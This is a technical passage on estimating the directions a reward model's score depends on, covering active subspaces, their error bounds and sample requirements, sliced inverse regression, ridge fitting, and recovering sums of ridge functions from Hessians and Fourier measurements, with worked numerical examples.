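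Other assumptions help less. If the direction is nearly sparse, meaning $\|a\|_p \le 1$ for some $p < 2$, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with $d$ at a fixed accuracy, but for some combinations of $p$ and $r$ it still grows exponentially when the required accuracy and the dimension increase together. If the profile is infinitely differentiable with every derivative at most 1 in absolute value, it cannot stay flat near the origin and then rise sharply, and a Taylor polynomial around the origin approximates $f$ everywhere on the ball. The number of queries then grows only slightly faster than polynomially, but the construction in Mayer and colleagues' proof would still take about $10^{13}$ queries for an error of 0.1 at $d = 4{,}096$.

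An investigator applying these theorems to a reward model can centre the ball on the hidden state of an actual response instead of the zero vector, which may not correspond to any text. If the gradient at that response's hidden state is clearly non-zero and the score depends on only one direction, about 4,100 queries or a single backward pass will find that direction. The investigator can test the one-direction assumption by measuring the gradient at a different response, since gradients along different lines would mean that the score depends on more than one direction.

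## Finding active subspaces from gradients

Comparing two gradients can show that a score depends on more than one direction, but not how many directions or how much each one matters. The active-subspace method estimates both by averaging over the gradients at many inputs, and it also applies to functions that are only approximately ridge functions. *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) develops the theory for engineering simulations, where a single run can require a lot of computation but some programs also return gradients. The paper takes the method's name from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis.

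### The gradient matrix

The method starts from a $d \times d$ matrix, the gradient matrix:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big].$$

The entry of $C$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the $i$-th and $j$-th partial derivatives over the reference distribution $\rho$. Machine-learning researchers call $C$ the average gradient outer product. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has $d$ orthonormal eigenvectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$. The active subspace of dimension $k$ is the span of $q_1, \dots, q_k$.

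The slope of $f$ at $x$ along a unit vector $q$ is $q\cdot\nabla f(x)$, so the mean squared slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q\cdot\nabla f)^2\big] = q^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big]\,q = q^\top C q.$$

Since $Cq_i = \lambda_i q_i$, the mean squared slope along the eigenvector $q_i$ is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The first eigenvector is the direction of greatest mean squared slope, and each later one has the greatest among directions orthogonal to those before it. Constantine and colleagues prove that, if $f$ has continuous partial derivatives, the mean squared slope along a direction is zero exactly when $f$ is constant along it throughout the support of $\rho$. For an exact ridge function, the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues therefore span the ridge subspace.

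Take three independent standard normal inputs $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the function

$$f = 2u + \tfrac12 v^2.$$

The gradient is $(2, v, 0)$. Since $v$ has mean 0 and mean square 1,

$$C = \mathbb{E}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2v & 0\\ 2v & v^2 & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 4 for $u$, 1 for $v$ and 0 for $w$.

The mean gradient is $(2, 0, 0)$, which misses $v$ because the slope along $v$ is as often negative as positive. Ordinary principal component analysis of the gradients misses $u$ instead. It subtracts the mean before computing the covariance, and because the slope along $u$ never changes, this leaves a matrix with 1 for $v$ and 0 for the other two inputs. To capture both $u$ and $v$, $C$ must be computed from the gradients without subtracting their mean.

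When the eigenvalues of $C$ differ, each eigenvector is determined up to sign. The eigenvectors therefore give the subspace a standard basis, ordered by steepness, which the ridge subspace alone doesn't have. This doesn't make the basis vectors meaningful, and equal eigenvalues leave the basis undetermined. For the earlier toy score $(x_1+x_2)\,x_3$ with standard normal inputs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 0. Every direction in the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors is equally steep on average, so $C$ doesn't resolve the rotation ambiguity.

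### From small eigenvalues to a small error

Suppose we keep the coordinates $y = (q_1\cdot x, \dots, q_k\cdot x)$ and drop the remaining ones, $z$. This loses nothing if the dropped eigenvalues are zero, and the Poincaré inequality limits the loss if they are small. The inequality implies that a function with small slopes cannot vary much. For a suitable distribution, there is a constant $c_P$ such that $\mathrm{Var}(h) \le c_P\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla h\|^2$ for every differentiable function $h$. For standard normal inputs, $c_P = 1$ in any number of dimensions.

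The argument has three steps, which *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) sets out in detail:

1. Fix $y$. The best prediction of $f$ from $y$ is the conditional average $\mu(y)$, and the squared error that remains is the variance of $f$ as $z$ varies.
2. Apply the Poincaré inequality to $f$ as a function of $z$ alone. The variance is at most $c_P$ times the mean squared length of the gradient with respect to $z$.
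3. Average over $y$. The mean squared length of that gradient is the sum of the mean squared slopes along $q_{k+1}, \dots, q_d$, which is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \mu(y))^2\big] \;\le\; c_P\,(\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d).$$

In the example, the best function of $u$ alone is $2u + \tfrac12$. Its error is the variance of $\tfrac12v^2$, which is 0.5, below the bound of $1 + 0 = 1$. The variance of $f$ is $4 + 0.5 = 4.5$, so keeping only $u$, one of the three directions, leaves 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, while keeping both $u$ and $v$ explains all of it.

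The Poincaré inequality for a standard normal input is exact for straight lines and becomes looser as a function bends more. For a quadratic such as $\tfrac12 v^2$, the mean squared slope is twice the variance, so the bound here is twice the error.

The same argument bounds the error for any $k$-dimensional subspace, with the mean squared slopes along the dropped directions replacing the eigenvalues. *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) explains that the active subspace minimises this bound. Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, stress that the subspace minimising the error itself is generally different.

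The constant $c_P$ depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the inputs form two separate, equally likely clusters, and $f$ is $-1$ throughout one and $+1$ throughout the other. Nearly every gradient is zero, so $C$ is close to zero, yet the variance is 1. The constant must then be enormous, and we can infer almost nothing about the error from small eigenvalues. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) shows that the constants needed for the standard argument are also unbounded for independent exponentially distributed inputs in two or more dimensions. The paper's generalised bound keeps the constant finite, but it shrinks more slowly as the eigenvalues fall. The hidden states of real responses need not be normally distributed and may well cluster by topic or format, so the value of $c_P$ is an open question for each reward model.

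The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the inputs. If we replace $u$ in the example by $u' = 10u$, then $f = 0.2u' + \tfrac12v^2$. The function is the same and $u'$ still accounts for 89 per cent of its variance, but the eigenvalue for $u'$ is now 0.04 and $v$ ranks first. Constantine and Gleich therefore scale every input to the same range. Gross and Parks (2021), in *Optimization by moving ridge functions*, instead assume inputs with mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance. For hidden states, the choice of scaling could decide the result, since a few directions often have far more variance than the rest. In standardised coordinates, each slope is weighted by how far the inputs spread along its direction.

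### Estimating the matrix from samples

Averages over thousands of dimensions rule out integration on a grid. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, analyse the obvious alternative:

1. Draw $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ independently from $\rho$.
2. Compute the gradient at each.
3. Average the outer products: $\hat C = \frac1N\sum_j \nabla f(x_j)\,\nabla f(x_j)^\top$.
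4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\hat C$.

As before, a singular value decomposition of the gradients can replace steps 3 and 4, which avoids storing $\hat C$. For the two million coordinates of a 500-token response, $\hat C$ would have about four trillion entries, while 200 gradients would have 400 million. Wycoff (2025), in *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension*, notes that software for computing gradients in very high dimensions has developed faster than the mathematics of the method, and extends the theory to inputs that are functions.

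With $N$ gradients, $\hat C$ has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues. If the investigator sampled 200 gradients, a spectrum that drops to zero after 200 directions is therefore not evidence that the reward model has only 200 active directions.

How many samples are enough depends mainly on how small an eigenvalue the investigator wants to estimate. Suppose no gradient is longer than $L$. Constantine and Gleich's result then implies that, except with probability at most $2/d$, the estimate of $\lambda_k$ has relative error at most $\varepsilon$ if

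$$N \;\ge\; \frac{8L^2\lambda_1}{\lambda_k^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log d.$$

The required number of gradient samples is proportional to the logarithm of the input dimension, so going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles it. It is also inversely proportional to the square of $\lambda_k$, so halving $\lambda_k$ while $\lambda_1$ and $L$ stay the same quadruples the number of samples.

The formula's constants are very conservative. Suppose $u$ and $v$ in the example $2u + \tfrac12v^2$ are two of 4,096 inputs, and $v$ is cut off at $\pm3$ to keep the gradient bounded. The formula then requires about 365,000 gradients for an error of 10 per cent in the second eigenvalue. But that eigenvalue is nearly the average of $v^2$ over the sample, which has a standard error of 10 per cent with only about 200 draws.

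Since $L$ and the eigenvalues are unknown in advance anyway, Constantine and Gleich recommend a rule of thumb,

$$N = \alpha k \log d,$$

where $k$ is the number of eigenvalues to be examined and $\alpha$ is between 2 and 10. For ten eigenvalues and 4,096 inputs, this gives between 166 and 832 gradients. The rule keeps the logarithm from the theorem but leaves out $L$, $\varepsilon$ and the size of the eigenvalues, so it carries no guarantee.

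Accurate eigenvalues do not ensure accurate eigenvectors. If $C$ had two equal eigenvalues, any rotation of their two eigenvectors would serve equally well, and small sampling errors would decide which pair came out. If $\hat C$ differs from $C$ by at most $\eta$ in operator norm, and $\eta$ is at most a fifth of the gap $\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}$, then

$$\text{distance between the true and estimated subspaces} \;\le\; \frac{4\eta}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}.$$

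The distance is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces, so 0 means that they coincide and 1 means that some direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. With eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.13 for the first eigenvector and 0.4 for the first two together. With eigenvalues 4, 3.9 and 0, the bound is about 0.1 for the first two together, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the first alone, so an investigator can trust the plane but not the individual eigenvectors within it.

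If every computed gradient lies within $\delta$ of the true one, gradient errors can shift each eigenvalue by up to $\delta(\delta + 2L)$ in addition to the sampling error, and the bound on the subspace error gains a term proportional to this shift divided by the gap. Even an error of 0.001 in each of 4,096 coordinates gives $\delta = 0.064$, and with $L = 4$ the possible shift is 0.52, half the size of the second eigenvalue in the example. This worst case requires errors that line up with the gradients. Independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001 in each coordinate would add one millionth to every eigenvalue of the expected $\hat C$ and leave its eigenvectors unchanged. Systematic errors, such as those from too large a finite-difference step, are therefore more dangerous than random rounding.

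### Choosing and checking the dimension

Because the error in the subspace depends on the gap between eigenvalues, Constantine and Gleich choose $k$ where the eigenvalues drop sharply. Users of principal component analysis commonly keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the sum of the eigenvalues instead. Romor and colleagues also allow such a threshold, or a dimension fixed in advance. Gross and Parks describe a heuristic based on the largest drop in the logarithm of the eigenvalues.

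These rules can disagree even in a simple case. With eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0, the largest difference comes after the first, which gives $k = 1$. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 1 to 0 is infinite, which gives $k = 2$. A threshold of 90 per cent of the total also gives $k = 2$, because the first eigenvalue accounts for only 80 per cent. None of the rules depends on how much error the investigator will accept.

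The eigenvalues may have no gap. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) points out that the eigenvalues for the earlier example $\|x\|^2$ are all equal when the inputs are uniform on a cube. Constantine and Gleich advise looking for another kind of structure if no gap appears within the number of dimensions the investigator can feasibly work with.

A gap in the estimated eigenvalues may also be due to chance in the sampling, which Constantine and Gleich check with the bootstrap. They draw $N$ gradients with replacement from the $N$ already computed, recompute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and repeat this between 100 and 10,000 times. If the bootstrap ranges of two neighbouring eigenvalues do not overlap, the gap between them is probably real. If the recomputed subspaces often lie at a distance near 1 from the original, the sample hasn't determined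 the subspace. The bootstrap needs no new gradients, but it also adds no information about the function. If none of the $N$ inputs fell in the region where a rare pattern raises the score, no resample will contain that pattern.

A more direct check is to measure prediction error. The investigator fits a profile to the kept coordinates of one set of inputs, uses it to predict the scores of a second set, and divides the mean squared error by the variance of the scores. In the example, this ratio would be 11 per cent with $k = 1$ and zero with $k = 2$ if the fit were ideal. A large error can mean that the subspace omits important directions, or only that the profile fits badly.

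Pairs of inputs can separate these two causes. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ share the same kept coordinates, and their dropped coordinates are drawn independently from the conditional distribution given the kept ones. Then half the mean squared difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ equals the error of the best possible profile, so no fitting is needed. For the example with $u$ kept, this is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac12v^2 - \tfrac12v'^2)^2\big] = 0.5$. The conditional distribution is easy to sample when the inputs are standard normal, but nobody knows it for hidden states.

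Romor and colleagues face the same difficulty when they estimate the profile itself. They avoid it by setting the dropped coordinates to zero and using the value of $f$ there as the profile. This takes less computation but is less accurate. In the example, it gives $2u$ instead of $2u + \tfrac12$, and the mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In a reward model, a hidden state with most of its coordinates set to zero may also be unlike any that a real response produces.

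### Using only inputs and outputs

For an investigator who has only a log of inputs and scores, sliced inverse regression (SIR) combines the slice averages described earlier into the matrix

$$M_{\mathrm{SIR}} = \sum_{r}\frac{N_r}{N}\,m_r m_r^\top,$$

where slice $r$ contains $N_r$ of the $N$ inputs and $m_r$ is their average, after standardisation. Its leading eigenvectors estimate directions in the ridge subspace.

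For $f = 2u + \tfrac12v^2$, SIR finds $u$ easily because the score rises with $u$. It misses $v$, however much data it has, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same score and so $v$ averages zero in every slice. For the toy score $(x_1+x_2)\,x_3$, SIR finds no directions, because reversing the sign of every input leaves the score unchanged. Glaws and colleagues show the same failure for the product of two normal inputs, and show that adding a non-zero constant to each factor breaks the symmetry and lets SIR recover both directions.

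Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), the related method that compares the spread within slices, uses the matrix

$$M_{\mathrm{SAVE}} = \sum_{r}\frac{N_r}{N}\,(I - S_r)^2,$$

where $S_r$ is the covariance of the inputs in slice $r$. An input that has nothing to do with the score has variance 1 in every slice, like $w$ in the example, and contributes zero. The variance of $v$ differs between slices, because the highest scores tend to come with large values of $v^2$. With fine slices, the entry for $v$ is at least $1/4.5 \approx 0.22$, and SAVE detects it.

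SAVE can also miss active directions. Glaws and colleagues construct a bullseye in two dimensions, with one score in the centre and the outer region and another in the ring between them. For suitable radii, the inputs have identity covariance at each score, so SAVE finds no active direction even though the function varies in every direction.

SIR and SAVE can both produce non-zero eigenvalues for directions that have no effect on the score when the input distribution is not elliptically symmetric, as with inputs uniform on a cube. SAVE needs much more data than SIR because it estimates a covariance matrix in every slice. For a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, each slice needs more than 4,096 responses just for its sample covariance to have full rank, so ten slices need over 40,000.

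Another option is to fit a simple model to the data and compute $C$ from the model's gradients. Gross and Parks describe this for linear and quadratic models. A linear model $c + b\cdot x$ has the same gradient $b$ everywhere, so it gives only one direction, and in the example it misses $v$. A quadratic model recovers the example exactly but has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients, or 8.4 million for 4,096 inputs. In either case, errors in the model's gradients carry over to $C$.

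*A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) reviews versions of active subspace estimation that use a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. According to the paper, this uncertainty can be hard to calibrate in high dimensions.

### Fitting the subspace directly

The methods so far choose the subspace by a criterion other than prediction error. Polynomial ridge approximation minimises the prediction error itself, over both the subspace and the profile. Constantine and colleagues use an alternating procedure:

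1. Start from a $k$-dimensional subspace and compute the $k$ coordinates of every input in the data.
2. Fit a polynomial in those coordinates to the outputs by least squares.
3. Hold the polynomial's coefficients fixed and adjust the subspace to reduce the squared error.
4. Return to step 2 with the new subspace, and repeat a chosen number of times.

Reducing the number of variables from 18 to four cuts the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of degree 5 from 33,649 to 126.

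The error is not a convex function of the subspace, so the procedure can converge to a poor solution depending on where it starts. For normally distributed inputs and a function with bounded slope, Constantine and colleagues prove that the active subspace is nearly stationary if the dropped eigenvalues are small, meaning that the error changes only slowly as the subspace starts to rotate. This suggests starting from the active subspace, although a nearly stationary point may not be close to the best one.

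They tested the idea on the drag of an aircraft wing section as a function of 18 shape parameters, using 20,000 simulations that returned gradients. For polynomials of degree 2 to 5 in one to four variables, starting from the active subspace always reduced the training error more than starting from the coordinate axes or random subspaces. An active subspace estimated from only ten gradients gave very similar results, and reduced the training error slightly more than one estimated from all 20,000.

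On held-out simulations, all starting points led to roughly the same test error, which stopped falling after about 500 training points. Increasing the number of directions from one to four halved the test error. In this experiment, the active subspace mainly saved computing time.

### When steepness is misleading

Everything based on $C$ measures importance by slope, and a function can be steep without varying much. Consider

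$$f = u + 0.05\sin(100w),$$

with $u$ and $w$ independent and standard normal. The second term is a fine ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.05. Its slope is $5\cos(100w)$, with mean square $25/2 = 12.5$, while the mean squared slope along $u$ is 1. The variance of the ripple is only $0.05^2/2 = 0.00125$, against 1 for $u$. The first eigenvector of $C$ therefore points along $w$, and a one-dimensional active subspace discards the input that accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance.

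| Direction kept | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ (the active subspace) | 1 | 1 |
| $u$ | 12.5 | 0.00125 |

The error bound holds in both cases, but for $u$ it is ten thousand times too large, and minimising it picks the worse direction. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) gives a similar example in which minimising the bound selects the subspace with the largest possible error. The paper concludes that the bound works well for slowly varying functions and poorly for small, high-frequency variations.

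More samples cannot correct this, because the eigenvalues are already accurate. A measure based on variance does rank the inputs correctly. The total Sobol' index of an input is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed, and it is 0.999 for $u$ and 0.001 for $w$. Constantine and Diaz compared such indices with slope-based measures on a seven-parameter model of a piston and a six-parameter model of an electrical circuit, and found similar rankings. The ripple example therefore shows that slope-based measures can misrank inputs for a particular kind of function, but we cannot infer from those two models whether a deep network is such a function.

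For functions that no single active subspace fits well, Romor and colleagues propose dividing the inputs into regions and computing a separate subspace in each. Each subdivision can only lower the total of the slope-based error bounds, but the actual error can still increase, as it does for a function they construct with a rapid oscillation in a narrow strip.

One remedy is to smooth the function before taking gradients. Averaging $f$ over small normal perturbations of the input with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-100^2\sigma^2/2}$ and leaves $u$ unchanged. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the eigenvalue for $w$ falls from 12.5 to 4.6, which is still larger than the eigenvalue for $u$. With $\sigma = 0.03$, it falls to 0.0015, and $u$ comes first. Long finite-difference steps have a similar effect. With a step of 0.5, the ripple can contribute at most 0.02 to the mean squared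 slope. Fitting a low-degree polynomial also smooths the function, because the polynomial cannot reproduce the ripple's roughly 95 oscillations between $-3$ and $3$.

The investigator has to choose the scale of smoothing, and too much smoothing removes structure that matters. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.03$ would leave a term such as $\sin(3v)$ almost unchanged, but $\sigma = 1$ would reduce its amplitude to about 1 per cent of the original.

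Direct ridge fitting chooses directions by prediction error, so its best solution is $u$, but whether it finds $u$ depends on where it starts. Constantine and colleagues examined $5x_1 + \sin(10\pi x_2)$, where the ripple direction $x_2$ has an eigenvalue of about 493 (their numerical integration gave 526), compared with 25 for $x_1$. The one-dimensional active subspace is therefore $x_2$, even though keeping only $x_2$ leaves a mean squared error of 25 and keeping only $x_1$ leaves 0.5. Because $x_2$ is a local minimum of the error, an optimiser that starts from the active subspace is unlikely to leave it.

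In $u + 0.05\sin(100w)$ the trap is narrow. If the fitted direction tilts from $w$ towards $u$ by an angle $\theta$, the best profile explains a variance of

$$\sin^2\theta + 0.00125\,e^{-10^4\sin^2\theta}.$$

This falls from 0.00125 at $\theta = 0$ to about 0.00035 at 0.9 degrees, then rises to 1 at $u$. A random starting direction in the plane of $u$ and $w$ has about a 1 per cent chance of landing inside the trap, whereas the active subspace lies at its centre. A profile of low degree removes the trap, because it fits only the $\sin^2\theta$ term, so any tilt towards $u$ improves the fit. Anyone who suspects fine ripples in a score should therefore run the fit from several random subspaces as well as from the active one, and compare the results on held-out points.

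## Separating many features when the reward is a sum of ridge functions

A function can have a short description even when no small subspace contains all the directions it depends on. Suppose that

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i(v_i\cdot x),$$

where each feature direction $v_i$ is a unit vector and each response $\sigma_i$ is a function of one variable. In a reward model, one term might rise with politeness and level off, while another falls once a response gets too long. If the $v_i$ span $\mathbb{R}^d$, the ridge subspace is generally the whole space. But 5,000 features in 4,096 dimensions still take only about 20 million numbers for the directions, plus 5,000 curves.

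Active subspaces can fail to identify any of the individual directions in a sum of ridge functions. One example is $f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \cos(v_i\cdot x)$, where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are unit vectors in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Rotating the plane by 60 degrees sends $v_1$ to $v_2$, $v_2$ to $v_3$ and $v_3$ to $-v_1$, which leaves $f$ unchanged because cosine is even. With standard normal inputs, the gradient matrix has the same symmetry, so it must be a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues are therefore equal and every direction is an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors don't distinguish the $v_i$ from any other directions.

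A neural network with one hidden layer is a sum of this form in which all the responses are shifted and scaled copies of one activation function. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the assumption restricts the reward only if $n$ is limited.

The case $n > d$ resembles superposition, in which a representation holds more feature directions than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small networks. The sum differs from superposition in that it describes how the score uses features rather than how a hidden state stores them. The score depends on only one direction of the last hidden state, so the sum is a hypothesis about earlier layers or some other choice of input.

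### What second derivatives add

If the responses are linear, the feature directions are not identifiable. The function $x_1 + x_2$ is a sum of linear responses along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $w_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, it is also

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1.4\,(w_1\cdot x) + 0.2\,(w_2 \cdot x),$$

and any other pair of independent directions would serve as well.

Curvature can remove the ambiguity. Let $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $f(x) = \sin(v_1\cdot x) + \sin(v_2\cdot x)$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

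$$\nabla^2 f(x) = -\sin(v_1\cdot x)\,v_1v_1^\top - \sin(v_2\cdot x)\,v_2v_2^\top.$$

Hessians at two suitable points span the family of all matrices

$$a\,v_1v_1^\top + b\,v_2v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} a + 0.36b & 0.48b\\ 0.48b & 0.64b\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $0.64ab$. A non-zero matrix in this family has rank 1 only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, which makes it a multiple of $v_1v_1^\top$ or $v_2v_2^\top$. An investigator who knows the family can therefore find both directions, up to sign, by looking for its rank-one members. Gradients offer no such test, because every combination $av_1 + bv_2$ is a vector like any other.

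The features can be separated only if their curvatures vary independently from point to point, so nonlinearity alone is not quite enough. For example, the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals $(w_1\cdot x)^2 + (w_2\cdot x)^2$ for every orthonormal pair $w_1, w_2$. Its Hessian is twice the identity everywhere, so the span of its Hessians contains no rank-one matrix.

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, turned this idea into an algorithm for $n \le d$ linearly independent directions:

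1. Find the $n$-dimensional ridge subspace from finite-difference gradients at $N$ random points, as before, and work in coordinates on it from here on.
2. Estimate Hessians at $N$ random points, treat each as one long vector, and compute the $n$-dimensional family that they span.
3. Among the matrices in the family whose squared entries sum to at most 1, maximise the largest singular value. The squared singular values also sum to at most 1, so the largest can reach 1 only if the matrix has rank 1. Repeat from random starting points until all $n$ directions have appeared.
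4. For each $j$, find the vector $b_j$ in the subspace with $v_j\cdot b_j = 1$ and $v_i\cdot b_j = 0$ for every other $i$. Then $f(tb_j)$ traces out the response $\sigma_j(t)$, up to a constant.

Step 3 works best when the directions are nearly orthogonal, so a preliminary change of coordinates is used to make them nearly orthogonal. If each run is equally likely to find any of 100 directions, finding all of them takes about 520 runs on average.

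Steps 1 and 2 use $N\big[(d+1) + (n+1)(n+2)/2\big]$ queries. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $N = n = 100$, this comes to 924,800 queries. Without the reduction to 100 dimensions, a single Hessian would take 8.4 million.

The tests used random networks with 20 tanh units in 20 dimensions. About 20 Hessians, the fewest that could span the family, were enough to recover all 20 directions with high probability, even when the directions were far from orthogonal. Gradient descent, given everything about the network except the directions, reached a low mean squared error with only about 50 samples, but its weights never came close to the true ones. So if a small network is trained to imitate a reward model's scores, a good fit on average does not show that the features read from its weights are right.

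The guarantee assumes that queries are exact and that responses have three continuous derivatives, so it excludes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function with a kink at zero. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) extends the approach to networks with a second nonlinear layer. Even for one hidden layer, *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the number of samples needed for unique identification as comparatively understudied.

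### More features than dimensions

A query algorithm published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026 requires neither $n \le d$ nor second derivatives. It assumes that every response is Lipschitz, with slope at most $L$ in absolute value, and that the sine of the angle between any two feature directions is at least $\gamma$. It tolerates query errors below a small $\varepsilon$.

The algorithm works with the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves $\cos(y\cdot x)$ and $\sin(y\cdot x)$, each varying only along its frequency vector $y$. A ridge function $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ varies only along $v$, so it contains only waves whose frequency vectors are multiples of $v$, and all its Fourier mass lies on the line through the origin in that direction. A sum of $n$ ridge functions has its mass on $n$ lines, even if $n$ is larger than $d$. For example, $\cos(3x_1) +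 \cos(1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2)$ has mass at $\pm(3,0)$ and $\pm(1.2, 1.6)$, which lie on the lines through $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$.

All the lines meet at the origin, so mass there gives no information about direction. The mass of every polynomial lies at the origin, including that of linear responses and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The Lipschitz condition excludes polynomials of degree 2 or more because their slopes are unbounded, so linear responses are the only remaining obstruction.

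To keep the integrals finite, the algorithm multiplies $f$ by a wide Gaussian window $e^{-\|x\|^2/2\ell^2}$. This thickens each line into a tube of width about $1/\ell$.

A grid over the whole space of frequency vectors would be far too large to scan for the tubes. The algorithm instead measures the total mass of all frequency vectors whose first $k$ coordinates are close to given values. It does this by averaging products of queries,

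$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\Delta}\Big[e^{-\|\Delta\|^2/4\ell^2}\cos(p\cdot\Delta)\; f\big(z - \tfrac12\Delta\big)\,f\big(z+\tfrac12\Delta\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ and $\Delta$ are independent Gaussian vectors, $\Delta$ varies only along the first $k$ axes, and $p$ holds the $k$ values under test. Consider a single wave $f(x) = \cos(y\cdot x)$. For a fixed $\Delta$, averaging over $z$ leaves about $\tfrac12\cos(y\cdot\Delta)$. Averaging its product with $\cos(p\cdot\Delta)$ over $\Delta$ then gives a large value only if $p$ matches the first $k$ coordinates of $y$ or $-y$. When $|f| \le 1$, every term in the average is at most 1 in absolute value, so the sampling error depends on the number of pairs and not on $d$.

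The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a random set of orthogonal axes. With high probability, the $n$ lines stay distinct when projected onto the first two.
2. Go through a fine grid of values for the first two coordinates, leaving out a small region around the origin.
3. From each grid point, try a range of values for the third coordinate, keep those with appreciable mass, and continue one coordinate at a time.
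4. Scale each completed frequency vector to unit length, and discard near-duplicates.

The number of candidates stays manageable in step 3 because at most one projected line passes close to any grid point. If the first two coordinates of $v$ are 0.02 and 0.01, and the grid point is $(0.06, 0.03)$, then the frequency vector must be about $3v$, which fixes its other coordinates. Once the directions are known, the algorithm estimates the Fourier transform along each line and inverts it to obtain the response.

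This version requires bounded responses. For unbounded ones, the algorithm smooths $f$ slightly and applies the search to its partial derivatives, which the Lipschitz condition keeps bounded. Before searching, it subtracts each derivative's value at the origin. A linear response has a constant derivative, so this subtraction removes it and the algorithm loses its direction. Its contribution to $f$ returns when the algorithm adds the constants back and integrates.

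By the main theorem, with high probability, the method returns a sum of at most $n$ ridge functions that differs from $f$ by at most $\varepsilon'$ everywhere in the ball of radius $R$. The number of queries is polynomial in $d$, $n$, $L$, $R$, $1/\gamma$ and $1/\varepsilon'$, and the query error $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than one over another polynomial in the same quantities. By a corollary, the method also recovers, up to sign, every direction whose response is measurably nonlinear. Under these assumptions, the individual directions are therefore meaningful, unlike the basis vectors of a ridge subspace, which are determined only up to rotation.

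The theorem doesn't state the degree of either polynomial, but the proof gives an idea of how much computation the method needs. Its grid for the first two coordinates has about $314\,\ell^6/d$ points. For bounded responses with slopes of at most 1 that change by at least 0.1 within a distance of 1 from zero, one lemma requires $\ell \ge 400$. At $d = 4{,}096$, that means $3\times10^{14}$ grid points, each the start of its own search, and the full proof uses a larger $\ell$. A practical version might need far less computation, since the proof isn't designed to minimise it.

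### What a log of scores can't supply

The algorithm depends on choosing pairs of points a set distance apart, which a log of past responses does not allow. For logged data with standard normal inputs, Bruna and Hsu describe an estimator called principal Hessian directions. It averages $y\,(xx^\top - I)$ over the data, where $y$ is the score, and in expectation this equals the average Hessian. For a sum of ridge functions, the average Hessian is

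$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_i''(v_i\cdot x)\big]\,v_iv_i^\top.$$

A response such as tanh curves one way on the left and the other way on the right, so its average curvature is zero and the estimator misses it. The estimator also yields only one matrix, whose eigenvectors are orthogonal even if the feature directions are not. Fornasier and colleagues get a family of matrices from random samples by weighting the data in different ways, but their method requires the density of the inputs, which is unknown for hidden states.

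Better estimators cannot remove the difficulty in general. For networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, gradient descent and any other method that relies on noisy averages over the data provably need more than polynomially many steps or extremely precise averages in the worst case. Even a single cosine response can be hard to learn, because when its frequency is high enough and the data are slightly noisy, an efficient algorithm for learning it would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume are intractable.

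Suppose $f(x) = \cos(10\,v\cdot x)$ with standard normal inputs, and we test a guess $w$ by correlating the scores with $\cos(10\,w\cdot x)$. If $w$ is off by 30 degrees, the correlation is about 1.5 millionths of its value when $w = v$. A learner that has only a log of scored inputs therefore gets almost no signal until its guess is nearly correct, whereas the query algorithm can narrow down the frequency vector one coordinate at a time.

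### The fit to a reward model

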